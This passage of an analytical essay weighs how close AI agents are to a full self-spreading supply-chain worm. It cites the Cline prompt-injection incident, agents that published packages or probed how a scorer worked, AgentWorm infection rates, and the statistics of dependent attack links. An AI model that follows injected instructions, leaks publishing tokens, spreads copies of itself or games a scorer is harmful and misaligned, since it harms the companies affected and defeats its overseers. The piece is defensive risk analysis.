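People who think the gap is small can point out that almost every incident involved a credential left where an agent or untrusted code could reach it. This was true at PocketOS, Hugging Face and Cline, and package worms spread by using such credentials. If an agent reads messages from strangers on a machine that also holds a publishing token, one successful prompt injection could give an attacker the credentials, the release and a way to spread further, and Cline's set-up was only one step away from that.

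Code for spreading the attack further is also available, since the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud became public in May. An attacker could give it to an agent, or manually carry out any steps the agent couldn't. OpenAI expects criminals to copy what its agents did and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat" to companies.

The gap may be larger, because PyPI removed Mythos 5's package quickly, human review stopped the malicious change in AISI's test, and the test agents ran without misuse filters.

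The Cline incident weakens the first and last of these points. The bad release stayed up for almost eight hours, even though a security company had spotted it within minutes. The agent was a released Claude model in a public product, not a test model with its filters off. In Khan's tests, the instruction only asked the agent to install a package, so a filter looking for hacking might not have flagged it. Newer models may be harder to fool this way, but the Cline evidence can't show that.

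Human review is a better defence, but not against a worm with a token that can publish directly.

I think the agents' goals are the best argument for a large gap between what has been observed and a full chained attack. Mythos 5 was trying to get a flag, and most of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how a scorer worked. Neither goal gave them an obvious reason to make copies that would spread among strangers indefinitely. An accidental worm would require an agent to conclude that endless spread helped with its task, and no known agent has done so.

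That argument doesn't apply to a criminal who wants a worm. The gap is small for a deliberate attacker, whose remaining work up to the fifth link looks like ordinary engineering, and considerably larger for an agent that strays without an attacker. Both would still have to outlast the defenders, and even the package worms, which publish faster than any agent is known to have done, have managed that only briefly.

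### Why multiplying the links misleads

Multiplying the chances of each link gives the risk of a full chain only if the links are independent. For example, with invented numbers, if each of the five links up to onward spread independently has a 50% chance of succeeding at a given company, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that all five links depend on one weakness, such as a publishing token that the agent can read. Every link succeeds at the half of companies that have the weakness and fails at the other half. Each link still succeeds 50% of the time overall, and the whole chain now does too.

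Reality is probably in between. If half of companies have the weakness, and each of the five links succeeds 90% of the time at those companies and 10% of the time elsewhere, each link still succeeds 50% of the time on average, and the full chain succeeds about 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵).

In Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm tests with Kimi-K2.5, the worm got into the agent's settings in 65% of trials, ran its task in 48% and passed itself on in 55%. All three happened in 40% of trials, more than the 17% that multiplying those figures gives, because the later steps mostly succeeded in the same trials as the first.

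Dependence between links can also make a full chain less likely. If defenders notice widely installed packages soonest, success at the fourth link makes the sixth harder. The public record mostly shows that single links have occurred, which isn't enough to estimate the probability of a full chain.

A shared weakness has one advantage for defenders, who only need to fix it once. In the in-between example, removing the readable token everywhere would cut the chance that the whole chain succeeds from about 30% to 0.001%.
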